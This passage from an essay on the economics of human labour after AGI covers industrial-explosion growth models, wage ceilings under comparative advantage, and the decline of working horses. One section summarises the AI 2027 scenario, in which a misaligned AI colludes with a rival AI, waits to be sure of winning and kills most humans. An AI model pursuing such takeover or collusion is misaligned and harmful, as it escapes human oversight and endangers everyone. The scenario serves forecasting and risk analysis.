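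That seems far too high for most physical jobs, because an earpiece can pass on only part of what makes the best workers better. An electrician who finds a fault in ten minutes when others need four hours mostly has more knowledge, which an AI can supply. A warehouse worker who moves twice as many boxes as anyone else may just be stronger. So the gain could be enormous in repair work but close to zero in lifting.

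The threefold gain for firms is probably too high, or at least counts some improvement twice. It comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Some of those firms do well because they have better machines, which an AI manager can't provide quickly, and some because they hire better workers. If better workers account for a factor of 1.5 in the threefold lead, better management accounts for the remaining factor of 2, and the total gain drops from 12-fold to 8-fold.

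A country can double its number of manual workers only if at least half its workforce now does other work. If 60% already do manual work, the number would rise by only two thirds even if everyone else joined them, and some of the others would rather live on savings or benefits.

With more cautious guesses of 1.5, 2 and 1.3, output would rise about fourfold. That would still be a very large gain from existing people, and it would raise V, the value of a person's work in the account of when an AI would keep a worker.

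Whether it would also create jobs depends on how much output the employer wants. In Davidson and Hadshar's figures, workers are twice as productive and firms run three times as well, so each worker produces six times as much. An employer that needs a fixed amount of output could then dismiss five workers out of six. One that wants as many factories as it can get would hire more people, since each of them now adds more output.

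### How fast could the robots multiply?

Human work has natural limits, so further growth would depend on robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires.

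He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The US government compiles them by asking businesses what they buy and from whom, then adding up the answers by industry. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

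An imaginary economy with one industry, which makes machines, shows how such tables yield a growth rate. To produce $100 of goods a year, the industry uses $40 of them as materials and needs $80 worth of machines, of which $4 worth wears out. If nobody consumes anything, $56 is left for new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows by 56/80, or 70%, a year, and if new machines start work immediately, output doubles in about a year.

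With many industries, the same balance has to hold for every product at once:

x = Mx + Wx + gKx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Mx is the materials the industries use up, Wx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and Kx is all the equipment they need. The growth rate is g, so gKx is the new equipment they must add each year. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g. Robots and computer chips count as extra equipment that each industry needs in place of workers.

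Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the costs and delays one at a time. These are the results if every plant runs around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 85% | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 79% | 11 months |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 70% | 12 months |
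| Also delays in building and delivery | 59% | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little because nobody would be available to operate the extra machines. If factories could also make the workers, investors could put far more of the output into growth.

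Binder's article claims that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, because in the series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though that is still very fast growth.

Forethought reaches a similar figure by a simpler method. US manufacturers produce new value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management could cut that to a year or less. Binder was one of two people who suggested this method to Davidson and Hadshar, so the result isn't independent support for his estimate.

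### More people in the factories

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has its robots and mostly makes the things needed to produce more. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition between the two, with people's consumption held at its current level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy output grows more slowly because power stations are expensive and the economy already uses a great deal of energy. With plants running as they do now, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Even with plants running around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years.

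This makes Forethought's timing for a tenfold gain look optimistic. According to a summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, the gain could happen "within a few years". Better management can get more out of existing machines, but people who lay ten times as many bricks need ten times as many bricks, and making those bricks takes fuel.

Binder thinks the slow start could also plausibly increase the number of people working in factories. Investors would want robots, chips and automated factories before anyone could supply enough of them, so they would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, making it worthwhile to run half-used factories at full capacity, which would take more workers.

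The investors would be in a hurry because a robot could pay for itself quickly. Suppose a $30,000 robot works around the clock at a job that a person would be paid $30 an hour to do. It would save $720 a day (24 × $30) and pay for itself in about six weeks. Covering the same hours would take more than four people, each working 40 hours a week.

A price of $30,000 is plausible. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. The calculation assumes the robot can do the job, which today's models mostly can't, and it leaves out repairs and running costs. But even if a robot cost $150,000, worked only half the time and needed $10 an hour of upkeep while working, it would save $240 a day and pay for itself in under two years.

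The same figures imply that wages could fall once robots are plentiful. If a robot lasts three years, its purchase price is about $1.14 for each hour of work. On Binder's assumptions, computing and power might add another 70 cents, for a total of under $2 an hour before repairs. While robots are scarce, their owners can charge almost $30 an hour for them, because that is what the alternative costs, and people's wages hold up. Once there are enough robots for every job they can do, their owners have to compete with each other, and the price of an hour's work falls towards $2, which is too little to feed and house a person in most rich countries.

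So wages in these jobs would depend much more on how scarce robots were than on how well people worked. A worker could earn $40 an hour one year and be too expensive at $5 a few years later, without getting any worse at the job.

### If people must still do one task in twenty

Some tasks, such as connecting cables by feel inside a cabinet, might stay hard to automate for a long time. Binder replies that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

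Suppose a country has 100 workers and twenty tasks, each requiring five people. Machines take over nineteen of the tasks. At the old level of output, only five people still have work. If output doubles, the last task needs ten people. At twenty times the old output, it needs all 100, and the country has no spare workers for further growth. If one task in a hundred still required people, output could grow a hundredfold before reaching that limit.

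This requires the 95 to be able to do the remaining task and to be where it needs doing. AI instruction would help them learn the task, but if it is repairing cables at thousands of remote sites, many people would have to move. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, and Binder expects that by then someone will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks.

The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but taken over no new tasks, 87% of the productivity growth in American business up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that people still do limit overall productivity, however good machines become at the rest. This doesn't contradict Binder's calculation, which begins after machines have learned 95% of the tasks, many more than they could do in 1950.

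The example also shows that jobs could disappear and come back. If machines learned the nineteen tasks in a single year, 95 workers would lose their jobs and be rehired only as output grew. If the machines arrived gradually while output was already booming, the workers might never be out of work. In either case, once everyone was doing the last task, workers would be scarce and employers would probably pay them very well, until a machine that could do that task put all 100 out of work.

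### What could slow it down

Companies often take years to adopt a new technology. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He points out that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet. But most of that spread was in software, which is easier to adopt than factory robots.

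Regulation could do more, because a government can refuse permits for automated factories, and if every government did so, the explosion wouldn't happen. Binder thinks at least one government would allow them, because a country with the robots would be vastly richer within a few years, and its rivals would fear falling behind. The tables that show what an automated economy could produce contain no information about what voters will allow, so this prediction is separate from the calculation.

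The tables are also old. The latest detailed set covers 2017 and describes factories built around human workers. Binder argues that this makes his growth estimate too low, since factories designed for robots would be more efficient. He acknowledges that oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years.

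A chip shortage may be a more worrying problem. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that chip production could hold everything up because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment required, so the economy could afford to spend much more on them. But he conceded that his model might not show a chip shortage, because it groups chips with other products. More spending may not be enough if only a few companies know how to make the machines needed.

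Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people can't use a new car every other day. One reply was that governments could spend any amount on an arms race. An AI pursuing its own goals might also want more factories, whether or not people wanted the products.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who shared the interview on a forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder makes a good case that steel, energy and machinery wouldn't prevent an explosion but leaves most of the uncertainty about AI and politics unresolved.

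### Hired in 2028, obsolete in 2029

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed story about what an AI might do with people during such a build-out. In one of its two endings, called "race", an American company and the government keep using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. The AI designs a successor, Agent-5, which by mid-2028 is far better than the best humans in every field.

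Agent-5 takes over many people's jobs, then hires people to build factories. The United States and China set up special zones where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Displaced workers flock there for "eye-popping salaries" and shares in the companies. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of construction, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028, the factories produce a million robots a month.

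By late 2029, people realise they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else either keeps up a pretence of working or lives on a generous basic income. The American and Chinese AIs have by then agreed to replace themselves with a joint successor that shares their goals rather than those of humans. It waits until it is very sure of winning. In 2030, the robot economy runs out of room and starts to expand around people. Within about three months the AI finds them too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

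In the story, the killing comes two years or less after the high salaries. The AI kills people because they are in the way and it doesn't care about them. Their uselessness alone doesn't explain the killing, since they live in luxury for months after they stop being useful. Robots let the AI kill them without losing its workforce. In the other ending, people slow down, keep control of the AI and survive, so losing their jobs doesn't have to lead to their deaths.

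The story's robot build-up is much faster than in Binder's model, which has about 20 million robots in total around the fourth year. This is partly because Agent-5 invents better robots and factories, while Binder assumes that technology doesn't improve. The story's growth rates aren't independent evidence, because its authors say they basically agree with Forethought's treatment of the subject.

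Lifland and Kokotajlo have changed their forecast dates several times. When they published *AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In February, they found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

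Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which pointed to automated coding around mid-2027. In November, after METR's findings about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They therefore forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. These revisions bring forward the expected arrival of AI managers, but not necessarily the production of a million robots a month.

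### A boom before the fall

If AI managers do arrive well before enough robots, the demand for human labour could reach its highest point shortly before it collapses. Suppose a building boom increases the amount of physical work by half each year, while the number of robots triples. All figures are in millions of full-time workers:

| Year | Work to do | Work robots can do | Work left for people |
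|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 81 | 0 |

In year 2, employers need 50% more workers than at the start, and wages have probably risen to attract them. By year 3, half of those jobs are gone, and by year 4 none are left. Someone who began a three-year apprenticeship in year 0 would qualify in year 3, when the jobs are already disappearing.

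The boom isn't certain. If robots became plentiful before the building began, or if a superintelligence went almost directly to nanotechnology, people might never see the high wages. If one task in twenty couldn't be automated for decades, the high wages could last much longer. People couldn't tell from high wages in year 2 which of these futures they were in. The share of the work that robots could do would be more informative, since it doubled every year from 10% to 40% while the number of jobs for people was still growing.

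## The working horse and the argument from comparative advantage

Working horses had a boom of this kind that lasted about seventy years. Britain and the United States had far more horses at work in 1900 than when their first railways opened, partly because the railways needed them. By 1960 nearly all of that work was gone. People who expect AI to end most human employment often cite the horse, and economists often respond with the argument from comparative advantage.

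### Railways that needed horses

The railways did put some horses out of work at once. Twenty-nine coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, shortly before the railway between them opened. A year later there were four, and two years after that there was one. *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a history blog post that draws on the work of F.M.L. Thompson, also describes Doncaster, a staging post for long-distance coaches. The town had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway arrived.

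But trains ran only between stations, so horses had to carry people and goods the rest of the way. Between 1851 and 1901, the number of horses pulling freight in Britain rose from 161,000 to 702,000, and the number in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 to 464,000. Railway freight grew elevenfold between 1850 and 1900, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). The country needed more horses even though the railways came to move much more freight for every horse on the roads.

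Cities were growing too, and they filled with horse-drawn buses, trams and carriages. A single bus needed 11 horses a day. Edgerton (2008) notes in *The Shock of the Old* that horse transport in Britain therefore peaked in the early twentieth century, long after the steam engine arrived. According to the Victorian Web, the number of horses in London rose from 11,000 in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900, and the number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910.

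The railways had raised the value of a horse's work (V in the account of when an employer would keep a worker), and the price of horses rose with it. In 1872 one railway company was paying £54 17s for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier. Anyone studying the subject in 1900 would have had seventy years of evidence that engines create work for horses.

### Tractors and cheap oats

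Engines small enough for streets and fields ended the boom. England had about 3.25 million working horses at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that American cities, mines and other employers off the farm had 3.45 million horses and mules in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925. The number on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960.

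Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. The first models were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between growing crops. A tractor that could do both went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling. In 1940, four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. By 1960, tractors supplied 97% of the pulling power on farms.

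The British railways were also slow to replace horses with motor vehicles. In 1933 three of them still used 13,472 horses and only 5,779 motor vehicles for collection and delivery, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor. A memo at one of the three recorded many cases where the company had switched to motors solely for speed. Slaughterhouses killed 719,500 British farm horses between 1939 and 1952, according to a charity's report quoted in Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*.

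Working horses became somewhat cheaper to keep as tractors spread, but tractors still replaced them. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and between 1880 and 1920 feed for horses and mules took up over a quarter of America's harvested cropland. Each tractor freed some of that land, which almost certainly lowered crop prices. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of tractors, which helps explain why farmers used both horses and tractors for decades.

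But a horse needs care as well as food. The figures in Olmstead and Rhode imply that American farmers spent about 1.55 billion hours a year looking after their working animals around 1920, or nearly 60 hours per animal. Cheaper oats didn't reduce those hours, and a farmer with a tractor could spend them on something else. The value of the horse's work fell below the cost of its upkeep even though feed, the largest part of that cost, was getting cheaper.

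American horse numbers have since partly recovered. There were 5.3 million horses in the 1999 count, almost all kept for recreation. US Equestrian reports 9.2 million in a study from 2005, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* gives 6.65 million for 2023, though the surveys didn't all use the same counting method.

The new demand was mostly for different kinds of horses. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, while the number of mules collapsed, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). An owner in Maryland now spends between $3,000 and $19,000 a year on a recreational horse, kept only because the owner enjoys having it.

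### One AI, one person and two jobs

An employer that could do everything better itself might still gain by hiring. Suppose an AI with a robot body and a person each own solar panels and use software, so both want clean panels and working programs.

| | Faults fixed in an hour | Panels cleaned in an hour | Fixes given up to clean one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

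The AI has an absolute advantage in both jobs, meaning it can do each with fewer resources, in this case time. But its opportunity cost of cleaning a panel is 10 fixes, while the person's is a tenth of a fix, so the person has the comparative advantage in cleaning.

Suppose the person and the AI both work eight hours a day and, without trade, split their time equally between the two tasks. They agree on a price of two fixes for each clean panel. The person cleans 80 panels, keeps 40 and sells the AI the other 40 for 80 fixes. The AI now has to clean only 360 panels itself, which leaves it 4.4 hours for software. It fixes 4,400 faults and gives the person 80 of those fixes.

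| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 panels, 4 fixes | 40 panels, 80 fixes |
| AI | 400 panels, 4,000 fixes | 400 panels, 4,320 fixes |

Both are better off, and would be at any exchange rate between 0.1 and 10 fixes per panel. The gain would disappear only if the AI were better at both jobs by exactly the same factor. The result also assumes that the person owns the panels and is free to refuse the deal, since an AI that could take the panels might prefer to do that.

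### The ceiling on a wage

An hour of the person's cleaning saves the AI six minutes. Nobody who can rent AI time would therefore pay more for that hour than six minutes of AI time costs. In general,

wage ≤ AI time needed to replace an hour of the person's work × price of AI time.

Suppose the person must earn $6 an hour to cover food, housing and other upkeep, and the price of AI time (including the robot) gradually falls.

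| Price of an hour of AI time | Most the person can earn cleaning | Most the person can earn fixing software |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30.00 | 30 cents |
| $100 | $10.00 | 10 cents |
| $60 | $6.00 | 6 cents |
| $20 | $2.00 | 2 cents |
| $1 | 10 cents | 0.1 cents |

Cleaning is the person's best job in every row, by a factor of 100, and an employer would still gain by hiring at any wage below the ceiling. But once AI time costs less than $60 an hour, the wage no longer covers upkeep. Comparative advantage guarantees that everyone has a best task, but not that the task will pay enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that we can't infer from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

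The ceiling also falls if the AI gets faster at the job while the price of its time stays the same. If AI time still cost $300 an hour but the AI could clean 1,000 panels an hour, it could do the person's hour of work in 36 seconds, and the ceiling would be $3.

The cost of people's upkeep may fall too, since AI could make food and housing cheaper. The outcome depends on whether it falls faster than the value of their work. For horses it fell more slowly, even though feed got cheaper, because they also needed land and attention that people had better uses for.

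### Will AI time stay expensive?

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs. He argues that AI, unlike people, needs computing power, which will always be limited, so its owners will use it where it earns most.

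In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can provide an hour's medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the AI could use the same computing power to earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Nobody would pay $2,000 for an appointment worth $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

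Smith argues that the opportunity cost of AI time will keep rising even if computing becomes extremely cheap, as some of his readers expect, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI.

This answer depends on AI's best uses staying valuable as computing power grows. Suppose companies build so many computers that the computing needed for one appointment earns only $700 when used for the engineering work. A patient can now pay $700 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 and come out $300 ahead. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so the patient would come out only $200 ahead by seeing her, even if she charged nothing. The doctor can't compete at any wage once the AI appointment costs less than $800.

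The doctor does worse here than the cleaner did, because the cleaner's slowness doesn't leave the panels any less clean, but five mediocre appointments don't add up to one excellent one. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2024) says he wouldn't choose a human surgeon if an AI had a higher success rate. He also points out that many jobs use expensive inputs that a worse worker would waste, and that explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. If the AI in the example took seven minutes to instruct the cleaner for each hour of work, hiring the cleaner would no longer save it any time.

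Newman's main objection is that people consume resources that could be used for other things. In emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024), he asked why someone who wanted only material wealth would feed and house inefficient workers instead of using the same resources to build more chip factories. Farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials for a house could go into robots.

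Smith replied that comparative advantage depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit only while nobody can cheaply turn energy into more of it. He thinks doing so may remain difficult because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. But he agreed with Newman that many people could become very poor once AI had replaced every human skill, unless there was such a limit, a law that created one, or some sharing of wealth. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith presented it as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

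So their disagreement is mostly about how long computing power will stay scarce. Smith could be right for a while. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that improvements in chips have slowed and that many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. But Smith's argument needs the scarcity to last indefinitely, even as AI helps design chips and build the factories that make them.

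### Why economists' models disagree about wages

Restrepo describes a world where, as long as computing power is the scarce resource, the value of one more unit of it falls steadily and then settles above zero. This contradicts Smith's view that the opportunity cost of computing power keeps rising, but it still leads to the permanent positive wage he argues for.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, doesn't have to expand. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people did all the work in one bottleneck, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so the economy would gain by moving some computing power there. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't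 keep any kind of bottleneck work exclusively human.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Restrepo's paper calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Fortune (2026) overstated this, describing him as arguing that most human work won't be automated for that reason. The supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than the ceiling, because employers leave a job to people only when people do it more cheaply than AI could.

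His result that total wages end up at least as high as before AI rests on a thought experiment. A small group of workers moves into a zone without AI, where they produce things as people did before AI. Their output there equals their old wages, while the AI economy loses output equal to their current wages. If markets already arrange production as well as possible, the move can't raise total output, so their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

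The argument fails when other resources are scarce, and it has two other weaknesses. It concerns only the total, so some workers can still lose. The proof also starts from an economy with no computing power, whereas people now face a move from partial to full automation. Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would gain from that move.

Whether a wage at the ceiling would cover upkeep depends partly on how much computing it takes to replace a person, and estimates vary widely. Suppose renting 10^15 operations a second costs $1 an hour. Restrepo's range for the human brain, 10^16 to 10^18, would put the ceiling for an hour of thinking between $10 and $1,000. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites an estimate of about 10^15, which would put the ceiling at about $1.

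Trammell and Korinek review what growth models predict if machines could do essentially all work. Like Restrepo, they find that workers' share of income would almost certainly collapse, but they conclude that wages could rise or fall. The direction of wages depends largely on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people, that is, whether some fixed number of machines could always replace a worker without loss.

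| Assumptions | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes, and no natural resource is scarce | Rise quickly as machines multiply |
| Machines are perfect substitutes, and no natural resource is scarce | Grow only as fast as technology makes people themselves more productive |
| Robots improve much faster than the technology people work with | Fall |
| Land is scarce, and technology improves people and machines equally | Stay level |
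| Land is scarce, machines are perfect substitutes, and only machines improve | Fall |

In the third case, investors can put money into robots or into equipment for human workers. As robots improve, investors put more of the money into robots, leaving workers with less equipment. If equipment normally earns a third of the income in human-run businesses, wages rise only if those businesses' technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do. For example, if robots improve by 20% a year, the businesses' technology would have to improve by more than 10% a year.

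Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how the good result can be followed by the bad one. Wages rise while some tasks still need people, as in the example where people kept one task in twenty. Once machines can do every task, wages drop to what the equivalent machines earn. If minerals or other materials are scarce, wages start to fall sooner.

The most optimistic case in the table and the wage ceiling rest on opposite assumptions. Wages can rise without limit as machines become more plentiful only if the machine time needed to replace an hour of human work also grows without limit. Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of computing can replace any kind of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if this is false for even one essential physical task, and finds that human labour could then stay necessary however much computing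 there was. For a superintelligence with good robots, Restrepo's assumption seems much more plausible, except for work that people want done by a person.

### What people can do and horses couldn't

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons why people should do better than horses. The first is that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, about a hundred times better at everything horses did, whereas AI's lead over people varies greatly from task to task. He notes that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of worker can replace another, is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 for these two groups.

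If AI and people were anywhere near as different as those two groups, scarce land wouldn't stop wages from rising. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. At a share of 5%, wages fall under Trammell and Korinek's formula only if the elasticity is above 20.

But the history of horses doesn't fit Tabarrok's description. For seventy years engines were much better than horses at long hauls and useless for delivering a parcel to a house. Early tractors could plough but not cultivate. Horses prospered because engines were imperfect substitutes for them, until engineers built engines for the remaining jobs. People's advantages over AI could disappear in the same way, so a low elasticity of substitution between people and AI today is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

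Tabarrok's second reason is stronger. People can use new technology, whereas horses can't drive tractors. Food prices have plummeted, but farmers still make a living because machines let each of them produce much more. Likewise, a person with an AI adviser could do work that nobody can do alone today.

Even so, somebody has to keep making tools that suit people. As tractors spread, manufacturers designed larger farm equipment for them, and newer harvesting machines worked better behind a tractor than behind a team of horses. If robots became the main workers, factories and tools might increasingly be designed for them, as in the case where investors stop buying equipment for people. People can learn to use almost any tool, but they can't learn to work in a factory without light, air or room to stand.

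His third reason is that people will own the AIs and spend much of the proceeds on things that people make. When farming and transport became cheaper, consumers spent the money they saved mostly on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. People can provide many of the things other people want, and some of those things are wanted because a human provides them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators come to see the athletes struggle. According to Trammell and Korinek, Korinek expects this kind of demand in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and in overseeing AI.

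The ceiling need not apply to this kind of demand, because no amount of AI time replaces a human singer for an audience that wants a human. Trammell and Korinek say economic theory can't tell us how much such work would pay. They note that total spending on horses hasn't approached zero either, although horses lost nearly all their former work. Restrepo thinks enough computing could overcome most people's preference for a human therapist or doctor, if the AI were always available and far better. That seems more convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, than for sport.

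*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that people will be missed because someone has to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. Some of this is also demand for a human specifically, since a court may insist on holding a person responsible. But a better AI could take over the checking, and computers already do much of it in mathematics.

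Tabarrok says he would be wrong if robots became as capable as people but stayed fairly expensive, so that they replaced workers without making society much richer. He says he would also be wrong if people came to spend most of their income on something only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world. Smith lists AIs owning themselves among his worries, but neither of these conditions involves that.

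### If the machines belong to the AI

Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people owns the robots, the power stations and most of the farmland, but respects whatever property people still have. People could still use tools, but the AI would lend them tools only when it gained more from that than from giving the same tools to a robot. People would no longer receive the profits, which in Tabarrok's argument pay for much of the demand for human work. The AI also wouldn't care whether a human or a machine sang a song or taught a child.

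People would still want these things from each other. But they also need food and energy, and if the AI produces those, they have to give it something in return. If each of the 1,000 adults in a town buys $30 worth of food and energy a day from the AI, the town has to pay it $30,000 a day. The town's singers, teachers and barbers can earn a great deal from one another, but that only moves money around the town.

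If the AI pays at most $2 an hour and everyone works for it eight hours a day, the town earns at most $16,000 a day. That is $14,000 less than the $30,000 it needs, and nobody has time left to sing or teach. If the town owned shares in the power stations that paid $30,000 a day, nobody would have to work for the AI, and people could spend their days doing the things they valued each other for.

The town would be nearly as well off if it owned enough farmland, because it could then feed itself and live much as people did before AI, like the workers in Restrepo's zone. The townspeople's skills and AI's lead over them are the same in every version of the story, so whether they could live on their work would depend on what the town owned and whether it could keep it.

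## Fur traders and ants: when a stronger party trades and when it takes

Trade theory assumes that either side can refuse a deal and keep what it owns, such as the town's shares or farmland, because it compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* shows what happens without that assumption. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. Suppose that England's ruler conquers Portugal instead. The ruler would still want each country to specialise, and total output would rise as Ricardo predicted, but the ruler would decide whether the Portuguese got any of it.

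Horses could never refuse. Native Americans could, for a long time, and Europeans traded with them for generations before taking most of their land.

### What the hunters had to sell

In 1670, the English king gave the Hudson's Bay Company a monopoly on trade across a huge part of what is now Canada. The company wanted beaver pelts, whose soft underfur made excellent felt for hats, but it had no way to collect them itself. Each of its posts on the bay had at most a few dozen men, and the beaver were spread across inland streams and ponds. Native hunters knew where to find them, could travel there in winter when the fur was thickest, and brought the pelts to the posts by canoe. They also supplied the posts with meat.

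The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis studied the company's account books and found that the hunters had real bargaining power. They complained about bad kettles, guns and cloth, and they could take their furs to French traders instead. When French competition grew in the 1730s, the company's posts paid more for furs. Hunters responded by trapping more beaver, and beaver numbers fell.

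Robbing the hunters would have made little sense. The company could have seized one summer's furs, but nobody would have brought any the next year. It also had almost no use for the land, except as a place where other people caught beaver.

Each of these protections later weakened. In 1821 the company merged with its main rival, so hunters in much of the region had only one buyer. Silk replaced beaver felt in fashionable hats. In the Rocky Mountains to the south, American companies hired their own trappers. Farmers wanted the land itself, which they could use without the hunters' help. In 1870 the company transferred its claim to the territory to Canada for £300,000, without the consent of the people who lived there. Over the following decades, Canada moved most Native people on the prairies onto reserves.

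### The price of land and the cost of a war

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled the choice between fighting and negotiating when settlers and a Native nation claimed the same land. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that the choice depends on what each side would lose by fighting or by negotiating, so better weapons on one side make violence more likely.

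But war is wasteful, so both sides should usually prefer an agreement. A simplified version of the model, with made-up numbers, shows how the agreement could get worse and then disappear. Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the nation living on it, and the winner of a fight gets all of it.

| | Settlers' chance of winning | What fighting costs them | Average gain from fighting | Most they would pay for the land |
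|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting is expensive | 50% | 60 | −10 | 100 |
| Fighting is cheaper | 50% | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Settlers get better weapons | 90% | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Taxpayers fund the army | 90% | 0 | 90 | 10 |

In the first row, settlers would lose by attacking, so the nation can safely refuse any offer below 60. In the third row, the settlers would pay at most 20 for land worth 60 to the nation, which may have to accept because a war would leave it with even less.

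Treaties also cost something, because someone has to find out who can speak for the nation, negotiate, and keep other settlers off the land it retains. If that costs the settlers 15, they would still sign a treaty in the third row, but the nation would get at most 5. In the last row, the settlers would attack. So the price of land collapses well before the settlers stop signing treaties.

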